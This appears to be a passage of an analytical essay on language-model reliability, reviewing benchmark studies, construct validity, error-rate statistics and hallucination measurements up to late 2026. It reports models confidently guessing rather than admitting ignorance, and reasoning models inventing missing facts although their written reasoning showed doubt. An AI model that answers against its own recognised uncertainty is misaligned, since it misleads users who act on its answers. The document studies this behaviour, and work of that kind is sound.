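In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection about length using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached, so that no answer was long even when the puzzle was hard. They ran each puzzle size, from three to ten discs, ten times. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so long answers can't have been the whole problem. When two copies of the model worked together, the results were worse, with trouble from four discs on. The pair mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without ever finishing.

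The results for River Crossing were very different. The team tested only solvable versions, with between two and 100 pairs. The model easily handled 100 pairs when the boat held four, and it had little difficulty when the boat held two, the kind of puzzle that had defeated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, and a puzzle that defeated one model wasn't necessarily hard for another.

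Even this careful paper has a stronger abstract than its results warrant. According to the abstract, reasoning models "effortlessly" solve instances with "over 100 agent pairs". But the experiment stopped at 100 pairs, and the abstract omits the low success rate with five pairs.

*The Illusion of Thinking* has continued to shape how researchers set up their tests. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi, with up to eight discs, because critics had found unsolvable or badly defined items among the earlier paper's other puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) accepts that single models collapse after five or six discs, and calls their reliability "fundamentally limited". It describes a system built around the models that completes a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a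 mistake. Marcus and the developers of this system start from much the same finding, but he concludes that language models are the wrong route to AGI, while they conclude that such models need a better system around them. The collapse alone doesn't show which conclusion is right.

Newer models have also improved on other puzzles. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning solved 6.0% of the puzzles when asked for a direct answer, and Opus 4.6 solved 27.3%. These are different puzzles, so the result doesn't show what Opus 4.6 would do with eight discs, but it suggests that claims about what models will never do are risky.

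Despite the early criticism, Marcus maintains in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the paper "still looks to be basically correct" and that language models remain unreliable on unfamiliar problems. Because this claim is about a general weakness, it can still hold after any particular fault is fixed. He had defended the same position before GPT-4 came out, against the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander argued that critics repeatedly find a trivial task that a model fails, declare that it needs true intelligence, and move on to another task when a larger model succeeds. Marcus replies in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the general kind of failure has to replicate, whether or not models still fail the individual questions.

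Both have a point. A developer can fix a published question without fixing the weakness behind it, perhaps by adding the question to the training data. Marcus's collaborator Ernest Davis also noticed that Alexander had re-tested only questions that the older model got wrong, which can reveal improvement but not decline. But if every repaired example is dismissed as irrelevant, no result can count against the general claim. Marcus partly addressed this problem by betting that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting GPT-4. A fairer test would also set the failure rate in advance, since anyone who looks long enough will find a mistake in almost any system.

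### What reaches regulators

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it must generally invite written comments from the public and consider them before it decides, so anyone can submit research like this. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counts the evidence that people cite in such comments on AI.

Tran and colleagues found 40 dockets, the public files on a proposed rule or request for information, that dealt mainly with AI and had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. They dropped the 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates and comments without usable text, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations. Checked against hand-marked comments, the model found about 90% of the sentences containing a citation, and about 82% of the sentences it picked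 out did contain one.

A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues began with the concern that companies might overwhelm regulators with technical information, but they found little support for it in the comments. They note that companies have other channels, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

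Preprints, papers posted online before peer review, made up 41.9% of the 4,451 citations to research articles. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some recent ones may still do so. Peer review does not guarantee modest wording, as the *Nature* abstract shows, but preprints also carry the risk that a regulator reads a version its author has since corrected. Lawsen, for example, later corrected the token calculation.

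Just over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work, and 38 of the 779 produced 54.8% of these citations. Those 38 included civil society groups, companies, universities and trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities, though Tran and colleagues present this comparison as exploratory.

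The counts show how much evidence commenters supply, but not much about how well they use it. A comment with ten citations may misstate all ten. Tran and colleagues did not examine the context of the citations, so they can't tell how often comments present a paper's tentative findings as fact. They also couldn't measure the effect on regulators, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Research on other rules suggests that the effect may be small. In an analysis of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

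Their own discussion also goes beyond these limits in one place. Shortly after explaining that the low citation counts are only indicators and don't measure a commenter's role directly, they call them "clear evidence" that businesses act as advocates for a particular policy.

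## Whether benchmark scores measure reliability

Measurement is the only one of the five premises behind a redesign that researchers can check without waiting for new models or trying out a remedy. The title of the 2024 *Nature* study calls newer language models "less reliable". The team recorded the models' replies to five sets of questions, so the premise holds only if those replies are good evidence of how reliable the models are.

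Psychologists have long had the same problem, because they can't observe a trait like conscientiousness directly and have to infer it from questionnaire answers. They call a test's success at this "construct validity". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for AI as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what researchers want to measure.

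Suppose an examiner wants to know whether people drive safely. A written test on the rules of the road lacks construct validity, since somebody can know every rule and still drive badly. A road test on dry Sunday mornings measures driving, but its conditions don't represent those that drivers usually meet. A two-minute drive through ordinary traffic has the right content and conditions, but it lacks statistical precision because it is too short to tell a careful driver from a lucky one. Making a test longer improves only its precision, so a written test with 1,000 questions still wouldn't measure how safely people drive.

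Bean and colleagues use construct validity as a broad term that includes representativeness. This section treats them separately because the *Nature* study does quite well on some of these points and less well on others.

### Why accuracy is not enough

The usual benchmark score is accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right. The *Nature* team was right to look beyond it. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) explains why formally, by treating a model's success rate as a function of task difficulty. Two models can have the same average success rate even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. The average alone does not distinguish them, and it cannot be used to predict how either would do on an easier or harder mix of tasks.

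Dhar and colleagues therefore also measure how widely a model's successes are spread over the range of difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the model gets right. The model's generality is defined as 1/S, where S is the spread. A small spread is meant to show that the model does well up to some level of difficulty and that its performance then drops sharply.

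A drawback of the formula is that the spread also grows with ability. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a spread of about 3.2. A model with an equally clean cut-off at 10 has a spread of about 9.1, so the better model counts as less general. The formula therefore compares models fairly only when they have the same overall success. Difficulty concordance, the corresponding measure in the *Nature* study, avoids this problem because it gives any clean cut-off the maximum score, wherever it falls.

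"Reliability" can also mean doing a job properly every time. *Beyond accuracy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 chatbots on a clerical task from a medical school. Each had to read a 60-question exam three times and fill in a table with eight details about every question, such as its type and difficulty. In completed runs, the chatbots got all eight details right for a median of 99.2% of the questions. Counting failed runs as zero lowered the median to 66.7%. GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no mistakes in the runs they completed, but GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each produced nothing usable in one of their three runs, and Gemini failed in two.

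Some of those failures came from the website rather than the model, as when Kimi reached a limit on its use of tools. Zhang and colleagues were therefore measuring the reliability of a product, and they used the word differently from the *Nature* study. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to "3913 + 92 =" is consistent, but it is unreliable in the *Nature* study's sense if its users expect it to manage easy sums. The *Nature* results reveal little about consistency because the team set the temperature to zero. Both uses of the word are acceptable, but a reader can't combine the two papers' results as if they concerned one property.

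### What the fall in avoidance means

In the *Nature* study, newer models avoided fewer questions than older ones but gave more wrong answers. Whether this means that older models were cautious and newer ones are reckless depends on what counts as avoidance.

Zhou and colleagues took the category of avoidance from psychology, where it includes procrastinating, making excuses and not answering. For models, they include replies that give a reason for not answering, either lack of knowledge or an ethical objection, and "non-conforming" output, which is text that happens not to be an answer. A raw model that follows "Add 3913 and 92" with six more exercises is continuing the text, as it was trained to do, and not hiding ignorance as a person who changes the subject might be.

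Raw models tended to avoid questions by producing stray text rather than replying "I don't know", so the decline in avoidance is only partly a loss of caution. In an invented example, a raw model avoids 50 questions out of 100, 48 with stray text and two with "I don't know". Its shaped-up version avoids ten, all with "I don't know". Avoidance has fallen by four-fifths, but "I don't know" replies have risen from two to ten. The shift towards such replies was less consistent in the study itself.

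Whether this undermines the finding depends on the claim it is used to support. The broad category is appropriate for claims about what happens to users. Stray text misleads nobody, so people who act on answers without checking them were exposed to fewer wrong ones when they used a raw model. But the category is too broad for claims about whether models recognise their own limits, because it includes cases where a raw model didn't treat the prompt as a question at all.

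The same problem affects the share of wrong answers among replies that aren't correct. Zhou and colleagues interpret a rise in this figure as models "increasingly giving a non-avoidant answer when they do not know". But it will also rise if larger raw models become better at producing something in the form of an answer. More generally, Bean and colleagues advise researchers to check whether an unrelated skill, such as following instructions, is affecting the score.

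Comparing only models that follow instructions reduces the problem of stray text. OpenAI trained both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 with human feedback, so stray text probably explains little of the drop in avoidance between them, and a loss of caution is more likely to be the cause. However, this evidence comes from two models made by one company, a much narrower base than 32 models.

The distinction also affects what a redesign must do. If the raw models had been cautious, developers could try to identify and omit the part of shaping up that removed the caution. If the raw models mostly produced stray text, there was little caution to preserve, and developers would have to train it in.

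### Whether the tasks are the right ones

Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher on AI and society at the Open University of Catalonia, praised the study in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions but objected to some of its tasks. He thinks anagrams, addition and geography questions are particularly hard for a language model, and he doubts that many people use one for these tasks.

Zhou and colleagues defend their five tasks as a mixture of core skills and realistic work. Addition is useful for studying difficulty because a model can memorise small sums but has to generalise to handle long ones. Researchers have used anagrams to study human problem-solving since 1916. The science questions resemble those that come up in education and research. For the text-editing benchmark, transforms, the team picked the kinds of work people most often use language models for and added tasks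 from administration, advertising, coding and retailing.

Kaltenbrunner's examples leave out science and transforms, where the models also failed easy questions. Zhou and colleagues report that these failures were most evident on anagrams, locality and transforms for the GPT models, and on science, locality and transforms for the LLaMA models. Addition is on neither list, although the paper opens with a failed sum. Transforms is the most realistic benchmark and appears on both lists, so the claim that the models lacked a safe area among easy questions doesn't depend on artificial tasks.

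The objection is stronger against claims about size and frequency. The summary indicators give each of the five benchmarks equal weight, so the three that Kaltenbrunner questions make up 60% of every average. If people rarely ask for anagrams, an average weighted by actual use could be considerably better or worse.

His other point, that these tasks are especially hard for language models, is in one respect a reason to include them. Models process text in fragments of words rather than letters, which puts them at a disadvantage with anagrams and may seem unfair in a test of intelligence. But if reliability depends on whether people can anticipate errors, these tasks are relevant because users are unlikely to expect models to fail at things people find easy. A few such tasks can show that the mismatch exists, but not how typical it is.

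### How other benchmarks compare

These weaknesses are mild by the standards of the field. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They narrowed these to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A team of 29 experts reviewed those 445 papers.

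| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| Paper defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% of papers |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of those definitions |
| Benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% of papers |
| Paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of papers |
| Paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of papers |

The last figure is the most damaging, because a paper can easily include an estimate of uncertainty. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead for one model is more than luck. Contested definitions are more forgivable, since no definition of "reasoning" or "harmlessness" would satisfy everyone.

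Bean and colleagues also give AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of a test with unrepresentative questions. Candidates may not use calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it solves the same kind of problem with large numbers.

The percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate, so the difference between 53% and, say, 58% isn't very informative. The reviewers also counted whether a paper offers evidence of validity, and that evidence can be weak.

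The *Nature* study follows the same advice well, particularly in defining reliability and varying the wording of its questions. But Zhou and colleagues reused published science questions, which Bean and colleagues advise against where possible because the models may have been trained on them.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the review's lead authors, tries to calculate how well benchmarks measure general abilities. It uses a large sample of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of models' benchmark scores. The idea comes from psychology. If several tests all depend on mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others, and a statistical model can estimate the hidden ability from these patterns.

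Larger language models are better at almost everything, so the main "ability" that the psychologists' method finds is often just the model's size. Computer scientists instead predict scores from size, but their method ignores measurement error and so fits the peculiarities of particular benchmarks. Kearns combines the two methods in a model where size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with an allowance for error. His model fitted the leaderboard results better than the psychologists' method, and it predicted scores on tests he had held back more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

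Given this result, scores on a "reasoning" test may rank models much as their sizes would. If so, the scores are weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

### Measuring demands instead of averages

Four of the 2024 study's six authors later helped a larger team develop ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which is described in *Nature* in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). The team starts from the problem behind Kaltenbrunner's objection, which is that people use general-purpose models for so many things that no fixed benchmark can represent them all, as the team points out in the paper's supplement. The team therefore rates what each question demands, so that results on one set of questions can help to predict results on another.

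The ratings use 18 dimensions. Eleven are general capabilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unusual a question is) and volume (how much material it contains). A written guide explains how to score each dimension from 0 to 5 or more.

A 2025 preprint of the paper by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues gives an example from psychology. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally isn't looking. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble may require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

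The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions as a check. The average agreement between GPT-4o and their consensus was 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect.
2. The team gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success against the level of demand, one dimension at a time. At each level, they left out questions that demanded more than that level in any other dimension. A model's failure on a hard logic question with little specialist content is then more likely to be due to the logic.
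3. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each plot and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The 18 results form the model's ability profile.

A model with an ability of 4 gets half of the level 4 questions wrong, so it isn't dependable at that level. A user who needs reliability would want to know at what level failures become rare, which depends on how steeply the curve of success against demand falls. The curves for attention and scanning are steep, with success likely at levels 1 and 2 and failure likely at 5. The curves for knowledge of the social sciences are much flatter, so the level of demand predicts mistakes less well.

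#### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The demand ratings also provide a test of construct validity. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues require a benchmark to contain a good range of demands on the ability its designers want to measure (sensitivity) and to demand little of anything else (specificity). None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both.

One benchmark, based on civil service exams, was meant to test logical reasoning. Its questions varied more in how much applied and social science they required than in their logical demands, which didn't meet the sensitivity requirement. MedCalcBench is supposed to measure medical calculation, but it largely tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a long description of a patient.

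These verdicts depend on GPT-4o's ratings and on cut-offs the team chose, such as an average demand of at least 2 on the target ability. A different cut-off might let one or two benchmarks pass, but it probably wouldn't change the overall result, since most benchmarks missed more than half of the abilities their designers had listed.

The volume of work in a question can make a model look less able than it is. The preprint gives the example of a question with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of such questions, even though no single sum is harder. The long Tower of Hanoi solutions in Apple's study likewise test both reasoning and the ability to avoid mistakes over many steps, though a user who needs every move to be correct still depends on both.

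#### The dispute about reasoning

Some researchers have said that language models can do complex reasoning, and others that they can do only trivial reasoning. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to differences between the tests. They illustrate this with one model, a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on four benchmarks that supposedly all test reasoning.

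| Benchmark | Accuracy | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.5% | Little reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Less reasoning than the hard version, but otherwise similar |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at about level 4, and sometimes 5 |

Someone who tested the model only on GSM8K could conclude that it reasons well, and someone who used only OlymMATH Hard, that it hardly reasons at all. The model's estimated reasoning abilities, between 4.2 and 4.5, are consistent with both results. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) therefore describes both sides as partly right.

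This account of why the scores differ is convincing, but it doesn't settle every dispute about reasoning. A critic such as Gary Marcus could accept all four scores and still argue that the successes come from familiarity with similar problems. The atypicality scale addresses that possibility, but only as far as GPT-4o can estimate what was in other models' training data.

#### How well it predicts

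Finally, the team tested whether the ratings can predict success on individual questions. For each model, they trained a separate program to estimate the chance of a correct answer using only the question's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess.

The main measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration error measures how far the program's stated probabilities are from the actual success rates, so an error of 0.04 means they are off by four percentage points on average.

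| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from tasks left out of the program's training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of it | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. GPT-4o was the most predictable, at 0.88 on familiar tasks. Universitat Politècnica de València's figure of "around 90%" is close to GPT-4o's score but well above the average for new benchmarks. For comparison, a language model that the team fine-tuned to predict success from the question text did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones.

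An AUROC of 0.75 is useful to a company choosing between models or deciding which questions to send to a person. It is too low to guarantee that a particular answer is safe, because the program wrongly ranks one in four pairs of a success and a failure. The programs also predict only success or failure, so they don't distinguish a wrong answer from an "I don't know", which matters a great deal for reliability.

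Still, the ADeLe data suggest another way to interpret the 2024 findings. Failures become steadily more common as demands rise, so some of the "easy" questions that models missed in the earlier study may have been demanding in ways people don't notice. If so, the errors follow more of a pattern than they seemed to, although that wouldn't help users who can't see it.

### How many correct answers are enough

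Even a valid test with representative questions can be too small. Suppose a model has probability p of getting each question wrong, independently of the others. The chance that it answers all n questions correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it makes no errors, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher error rate would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time. The bound is roughly 3/n when n is reasonably large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

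| Questions or runs without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 105 | 2.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Claiming an error rate below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 trials.

The smaller numbers in the table correspond to real tests. In the clerical task from the medical school, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in the whole table correctly in all three runs. Even this perfect result is statistically compatible with a model that fails more than half the time. In the 2024 *Nature* study, each of the 30 difficulty levels contains about 105 sums, or 24 text-editing tasks. Using 15 wordings doesn't provide 15 times as many independent tests, because a model that fails at a sum in one wording is more likely to fail at it in another. So even a model that made no errors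 at the easiest level of addition could have a true error rate of almost 3% at that level.

The study could detect the absence of a safe area much more easily than it could have confirmed one. A single wrong answer, correctly marked, refutes the claim that a model never fails at easy sums, but no number of right answers can prove it. The study's negative results are fairly secure for this reason, and also because many of the error rates were large. A model that gets 60% of 105 independent questions right has a margin of error of only about nine points either way. Showing that a newer model does have a safe area will require a much bigger test.

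Tests meant to confirm very low error rates will also need better marking. Zhou and colleagues' limit on reply length left room for the answer in about 99% of cases. That is adequate for studying error rates of 10% or 40%, but a test can't confirm an error rate of 0.1% if the limit cuts off even a few correct answers in a thousand.

An upper bound is one way to express what a clean result is worth. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses another, the likelihood ratio. This is a preprint by a single author, but the calculation is standard and easy to check. Kaur is concerned with harmful replies, and the same mathematics applies to wrong ones. Take two hypotheses about a model, a worrying failure rate p₁ and an acceptable one p₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

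[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the result is equally likely under both hypotheses and so gives no reason to prefer either. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the result favours the acceptable rate. Kaur works out the case of 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, with the acceptable rate always half the worrying one. Converted from bits, the unit that Kaur uses, the results are:

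| Worrying rate p₁ | Acceptable rate p₀ | Ratio for no failures | Ratio for exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.997 | 1.995 |

If the two rates are considered equally likely at first, these ratios mean that a clean result reduces the probability of the worrying rate from 50% to about 7% in the top row and about 44% in the third, and barely changes it in the last. The 520 clean replies are therefore strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean trials in the top row and about 4,600 in the third.

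In the top two rows of the last column, one failure in 520 trials counts in favour of the acceptable rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in that many trials. Although a single failure disproves the claim that a model never fails, it can still be evidence that failures are rare.

These calculations all assume that the trials resemble the cases at issue. Kaur lists this as a separate condition from sample size, and a larger n does not help satisfy it. If a model unscrambles 3,000 anagrams without an error, the upper bound on its error rate for anagrams of that kind is 0.1%, but this result can't be used to bound its error rate for lists of a patient's drugs.

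## Whether the findings hold for later models

The next premise, persistence, is that the flaw also appears in later models. Even a much larger test of the 2023 models wouldn't support this.

### Three claims of different reach

The title of the *Nature* study could be a claim about the 32 models Zhou and colleagues tested, every model built the same way, or all general-purpose AI.

The study alone can support the claim about the 32 models. That claim can't go out of date, because later models don't change what a careful test showed about GPT-4 as it stood in June 2023. But it gives developers little reason to change course if their newer models behave differently.

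A claim about a way of building models needs results from several generations of models and more than one developer. It also needs a description of those models precise enough to tell whether a new one belongs with them. The description "trained on a large amount of text, then adjusted using human feedback" fits GPT-4, but it also fits reasoning models, whose developers have added a further stage of training. If a model fits the description but lacks the claimed flaw, the claim doesn't hold for all such models, though it may still hold for most.

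No set of test results can establish a claim about all general-purpose AI, since that includes systems nobody has designed. Such a claim would need an argument that any system able to do many kinds of task must have the flaw, whatever its design. That argument would also undercut much of the recommendation, because if every general-purpose system had to be unreliable, the only redesign that could help would be to narrow the range of tasks.

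The recommendation therefore depends on the claim about a way of building models, which is harder to support than the claim about 32 models. Later tests can at least confirm or weaken it.

### The objection on publication day

The objection that the models were too old came on 25 September 2024, the day the study appeared. In reactions gathered by Science Media Centre Spain, Andreas Kaltenbrunner said perhaps the study's biggest limitation was the absence of o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. He thought it might ease some of the problems. Pablo Haya Coll, who had seen o1 do better on the paper's own examples, went further, calling it a new paradigm designed for exactly the kind of problem in the study's test sets. Josep Curto, who directs a master's degree in business intelligence and big data at the Open University of Catalonia, was more forgiving, noting that new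 models appear every week, so a study like this has to fix its list at some point.

If *Nature* received the paper in June 2023, as Haya says, the team must have added LLaMA-2 to its list during review, because Meta didn't release that model until July 2023.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues answered with anecdotal examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. They grouped the examples under the paper's three themes in a public document.

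To illustrate errors on easy tasks, the document pairs a success on a hard task with a failure on a much easier one of the same type. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but it turned "myyum" into "mummy" when the answer was "yummy". Such pairs can't show how common the mismatch is, because whoever picks them can choose from all the failures. The study has 1,570 anagrams, so a model that got 99% of the easier half right would still fail on about eight, and any of those failures would look absurd beside a 19-letter success.

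The examples on avoidance are better evidence because Zhou and colleagues drew the tasks at random from the hardest 1% in each subject, which removes the worst of the selection problem. The two o1 models often worked for 50 to 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of replying that the task was beyond them. But the document has no totals, so a reader can't tell whether the models declined one hard task in 50 or one in five.

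The examples on wording, which each show a prompt that worked and a rephrasing that failed, are the weakest. The team ran LLaMA at temperature zero but used the other three models through their ordinary chat windows, where replies vary by chance. Because the team tried each wording only once, those three models could have produced one success and one failure even if the prompt had not changed.

Haya's informal test used problems that GPT-4 had failed, so it has the opposite bias, the same one Ernest Davis noticed in Scott Alexander's re-test. Haya's observation is compatible with the team's document, since a model can be much better than GPT-4 and still fail at "myyum". Only a systematic test could show how common the failures were.

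### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is such a test for one of the three themes. It tests whether models avoid giving a definite answer when one would be a mistake. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The right reply is to ask what the dog weighs.

The benchmark combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, some depend on personal opinion or on events after the model's training, and some lack a necessary fact. To make more of that last type, the researchers took published maths and science questions and deleted everything before the final sentence. They measured how often each of 20 models abstained when it should have. A small language model marked the replies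 and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample.

Model size made almost no difference to how well models abstained. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, was no better on average. Results ranged from near-perfect on one dataset of questions with no known answer to near zero on a medical dataset with missing details.

The most relevant result for the objection about o1 comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, so each pair shared the same architecture and original training text. The reasoning versions were more accurate on questions that had answers, but they abstained 24% less on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, the subjects their reasoning training had concentrated on. In some cases they invented the missing fact and calculated an answer from it.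 When the researchers let one of the models reason for longer, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The models had often detected the problem. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same gap and interprets it as a model recognising that a problem has no solution but failing to say so.

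Haya and Kaltenbrunner were therefore right to expect that reasoning would bring more correct answers, but in these comparisons it did not make models more willing to decline. *AbstentionBench* has the same weakness as the study it helps to update, since its models date from 2024 and early 2025. It also tests a slightly different skill, which is noticing that a question leaves out a necessary fact. Every question in the *Nature* study has an answer, so a model should decline only when it doesn't know that answer.

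In *AbstentionBench*, the first two stages of shaping up a raw Llama model made it abstain more in most situations, whereas shaping up reduced avoidance in the *Nature* study. The most likely reason is that the two studies define avoidance differently. *AbstentionBench* looks for replies that hold back from answering, for instance by admitting ignorance or pointing out what is missing, so it rarely counts the stray text from raw models that Zhou and colleagues counted as avoidance.

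### Guessing and knowing, measured apart

The best series of results on whether models admit ignorance comes from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and publishes the rankings. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 short factual questions in law, health, business, software and other fields. The models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

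A second model sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Three measures follow:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, c/(c + p + i + a).
- The hallucination rate is i/(p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among all replies that aren't fully correct.
- The index is 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a), so a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining costs nothing.

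Apart from the partial answers, the hallucination rate is the same as i/(a + i) in the *Nature* study. The test is therefore a fair check on whether models still give wrong answers when they could decline, though its questions are harder and it includes an instruction that the earlier models were not given.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The scores were low partly because Jackson and colleagues had tried the questions on leading models and kept the set difficult. They acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. The differences between models are more informative than their absolute scores.

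| Model | Reported | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | about 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | about 49% | about 31% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | about 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 57% | 86% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
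| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, and the October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Every figure marked "about" is calculated from the published scores. The October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable with the others.

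Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 the hallucination rate went up, yet the share of questions with a wrong answer fell by about 12 points. GPT-5.5 could answer more questions correctly, so it had fewer occasions to guess. A critic could therefore accurately report that OpenAI's models had become slightly more likely to guess when they lacked the answer, even though they were wrong less often. The share of wrong answers, in the last column, matters most to somebody who acts on every answer. The hallucination rate matters more to somebody who wants to know what a model does when it lacks the answer, which is the behaviour Zhou and colleagues wanted developers to change.

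The rate is a flawed measure of progress because it covers only the questions each model missed, and a model that answers more questions correctly is left with harder ones. Part of any difference between models' rates may therefore come from the difficulty of the remaining questions rather than from caution.

Even so, the changes within each company's line of models are too large to dismiss. The figure rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was four points higher than its predecessor's, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Google's line changed even more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives 88% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder reports 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon is at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, the lowest of any model in the October edition.

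The Gemini 4 results suggest that the flaw wasn't built in, at least for questions of this type and with this prompt. Less than a year earlier, in November 2025, someone could have concluded that it was, because two generations of Google's models had an identical 88%. Whether the Gemini 4 models refute the claim about a way of building models depends on what Google changed, which the scores don't show. They are a counterexample if Google applied the same methods better, but if it changed what it trains the models to do, they may be an early example of the shift that Zhou and colleagues asked for.

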